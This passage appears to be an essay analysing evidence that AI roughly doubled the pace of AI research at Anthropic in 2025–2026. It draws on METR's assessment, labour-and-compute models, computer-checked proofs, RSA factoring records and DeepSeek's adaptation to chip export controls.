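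Reports from outside Anthropic describe smaller gains. Engineers and researchers surveyed by METR (2026) thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, compared with a 1.3-fold gain a year earlier. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of past studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

### Whether progress sped up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough study of the results. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff. METR concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have probably improved on well-specified tasks about twice as fast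 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

The public evidence for a doubling is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check whether it supports a doubling more strongly than the index does.

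Anthropic's own estimates rose during the year. In April the company called the acceleration from AI "well short" of a sustained doubling and attributed it more to engineering than to research judgement. In August it told the public that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2", while the central estimate in its private report was just below 2 (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

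Claude wrote most of Anthropic's code several months before the company thought progress was close to doubling. Researchers may have needed some of that time to reorganise their work around Claude. But Claude also became much more capable in those months, and no one can separate the two effects using the public figures.

A change of method can nearly double the pace of progress with little AI labour. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Humans still did nearly all AI research then. METR thinks about 80% of the present acceleration is due to AI, but that other causes probably had a large influence in late 2025. The index may make the acceleration look more general than it is. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and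 mathematics, where software can check answers and laboratories can easily train models.

### How much labour the speed-up took

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, infers from a doubling of overall progress how much the labour behind it increased. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so better software must have. Software has to improve three times as fast to double overall progress if it normally provides half of it, or 2.5 times as fast if it provides two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of this speedup is due to AI.

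She then assumes a Cobb-Douglas function in which labour and experiment compute matter equally. Under this assumption, the increase in labour is the square of the increase in software progress, or four- to ninefold. Faster research also uses up ideas sooner, so the increase needed today is larger, perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold.

The agreement between these figures is only weak evidence that the elasticity of substitution is 1. If we take the staff's figure at face value and assume equal weights and no extra compute, twelve times the labour would make research 3.5 times as fast if methods had fully adapted, and 2.6 times as fast if they had not adapted at all and ρ were −0.4. Cotra's range of 2 to 3 is compatible with the second result, and with the first if ideas have become somewhat harder to find. Even with no adaptation, Anthropic's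 research would have been only about a quarter slower than with full adaptation, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate. After a thousandfold increase in labour, it would be 85% slower.

### Whether compute grew as well

A laboratory hardly needs to adapt its research methods if its compute grows along with its labour. Karthik Tadepalli, whose model of efficiency and capability left out experiment compute, raises this possibility in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). He argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, the company gains by giving them proportionally more compute for experiments. He uses Greenblatt's formula with slightly different exponents, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute.

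If labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) and compute for 45%. Dividing the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI in the same proportions leaves 44% for AI and 36% for the extra compute. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause, but not an increase in compute for experiments.

Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, describes where the argument could fail. The argument assumes that extra compute always costs the same, although a company that wants more chips for research has to buy them or take them from training and customers. But for AI's share to reach 80%, the cost of additional compute would have to rise about two and a half times with every doubling. Anthropic might also have been slow to move chips between uses, but to reach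 80% that way, it would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli would be "shocked" by that because he thinks frontier laboratories constantly reconsider how they divide their compute.

This argument infers what a sensible company would do and doesn't measure what Anthropic did. Even so, it limits how far METR's most encouraging finding supports the fast view. METR saw no significant shortage of experiment compute ahead in the next twelve months, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in that time. But Anthropic can avoid a shortage by buying chips, while a software intelligence explosion, by definition, has to happen without more of them. METR analysed the possible bottlenecks, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*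 (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted that part.

### Whether experiments changed

Researchers at Anthropic say they are running many more experiments. One says that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which work, another credits Claude with letting them try far more at the same time, and a third says they are no longer limited by code, only by "ideas & compute". These remarks, which Barlark quotes, point to a real change in research habits within about a year. But trying ten ideas instead of thinking hard about one uses up compute, so it suits a laboratory whose supply is growing. If Anthropic's supply of chips stopped growing, its researchers might have to unlearn the habit.

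Some evidence suggests that AI could help laboratories choose experiments better. Anthropic tested Claude at difficult points in real research sessions by comparing its choice of next step with a human researcher's. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A gain of 13 percentage points in five months is fast, but estimating the compute saved would require knowing how many runs the better choices avoided.

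There is even less public evidence on the size of experiments. One of the three measurements in Anthropic's September post concerns how the company allocates its compute, but only at a single point in time. Repeating the measurement could show whether experiments were using less compute per finding, if Anthropic also counted the experiments and their results.

New models can also make research methods out of date, as the comparison of harnesses suggested, and the models are changing quickly. Kinniment and colleagues measure tasks by how long they take skilled humans, and estimate that the length models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. That length was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach 27 hours on new tasks. A way of dividing work that suited agents with a one-hour limit would leave much of the newer agents' ability unused.

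On the other hand, this gradual growth gives laboratories time to prepare. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads most of Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and automation is nearly complete by the end of that year. On that timeline, almost two years would pass between the first appreciable share of AI-led research and full automation. The models of adaptation in which labour jumps a thousandfold overnight leave out this period, when researchers could already find some of the methods they will need.

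### Proofs that needed no experiments

Mathematics shows more clearly how fast AI can work when it does not have to wait for experiments. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the proof in 11 days. In 2024 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had begun a five-year project whose first aim was only to reduce the theorem to results known by the end of the 1980s.

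A month later Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its staff directed dozens of agents, which finished in 24 days and found mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

Both projects suggest that an automated laboratory could rewrite its code base or experiment pipeline in weeks. Like formal proof, such work can be divided into many pieces that software can check with little compute. An agent can use a proof checker to see at once whether a step is valid, so it is possible to make thousands of attempts in a day. In the same 24 days, a laboratory could complete only three rounds of week-long training runs, however many agents it had.

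The agents also had the advantage of working on theorems that humans had already proved, whereas nobody knows which research methods would suit a thousand times today's labour. Each project used dozens of agents, so neither tested whether thousands could work together without getting in each other's way, which is the problem Trammell raises.

### A known method on different hardware

The factoring records of September 2026 come closer to adaptation, because AI agents adapted an old method to new machines. RSA challenge numbers are products of two large primes, and factoring them tests the strength of a common kind of encryption. The public record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. Eric Lu of the software company Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September with its agent Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September with Claude. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With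 Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) explains that the agents modified existing open-source software to run on GPUs, the type of chip that AI laboratories use, and ran it on idle machines.

The sixteen days separate the two records and don't measure how long either project took. The six-year wait before them also doesn't show how long humans would have needed, since few people may have been trying. But the episode shows that a possible refit can go undone for years and then happen quickly once agents make the programming easy. AI laboratories may have similar unused opportunities in their own software.

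The agents broke the records by using idle chips and did not have to discover a new algorithm. Anyone can also check a factorisation by multiplying two numbers. During a software intelligence explosion, an AI laboratory would gain from similar work only to the extent that its chips were idle or running inefficient code. Once all its chips were running efficient code, it would have to learn more from each experiment instead.

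### DeepSeek under export controls

DeepSeek had to adapt to a shortage of compute. In October 2022 the United States barred exports of Nvidia's best AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version with less than half the bandwidth between chips. A second rule barred the H800 too in October 2023. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in July 2023, and the company trained its models on H800s.

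DeepSeek's improvements came in steps. *DeepSeek-V2* (DeepSeek, 2024), published in May 2024, describes a model that cost 42.5% less to train than the company's previous large model, released about six months earlier. The new model used only a small part of its network for each token and needed far less memory to keep track of long texts. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* followed in December 2024. By then the engineers had learned to do much of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise, and to schedule the work so that chips kept calculating while they exchanged data. They trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, and this scheduling suited the chips' weak connections.

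V3 came out 17 months after the company was founded and 26 months after the first export rule. Human engineers therefore needed one to two years to build a full set of methods for their limited hardware, although they found useful savings within the first year. This is much faster than electrification, which took decades, but slower than the fast view requires.

DeepSeek is only a rough guide to an automated laboratory, which might adapt more slowly or more quickly. DeepSeek's shortage was far less than a thousandfold, and some of its methods would have saved money on any chips, so they were not purely a response to scarcity. The company also improved how it trained models, which is a different task from finding ways to do research with fewer experiments. But automated researchers would think much faster. The main training run for V3 took just under two months. If the other 15 months had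 been spent only on thinking, researchers who thought 30 times as fast would have finished that part in about two weeks, and the whole effort would have taken two and a half months. Much of those 15 months surely went on waiting for smaller runs, so the real saving would have been smaller.

Moving to another manufacturer's chips has been harder. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to training on Nvidia's. Running a finished model for users is easier than training a new one, and in December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*.
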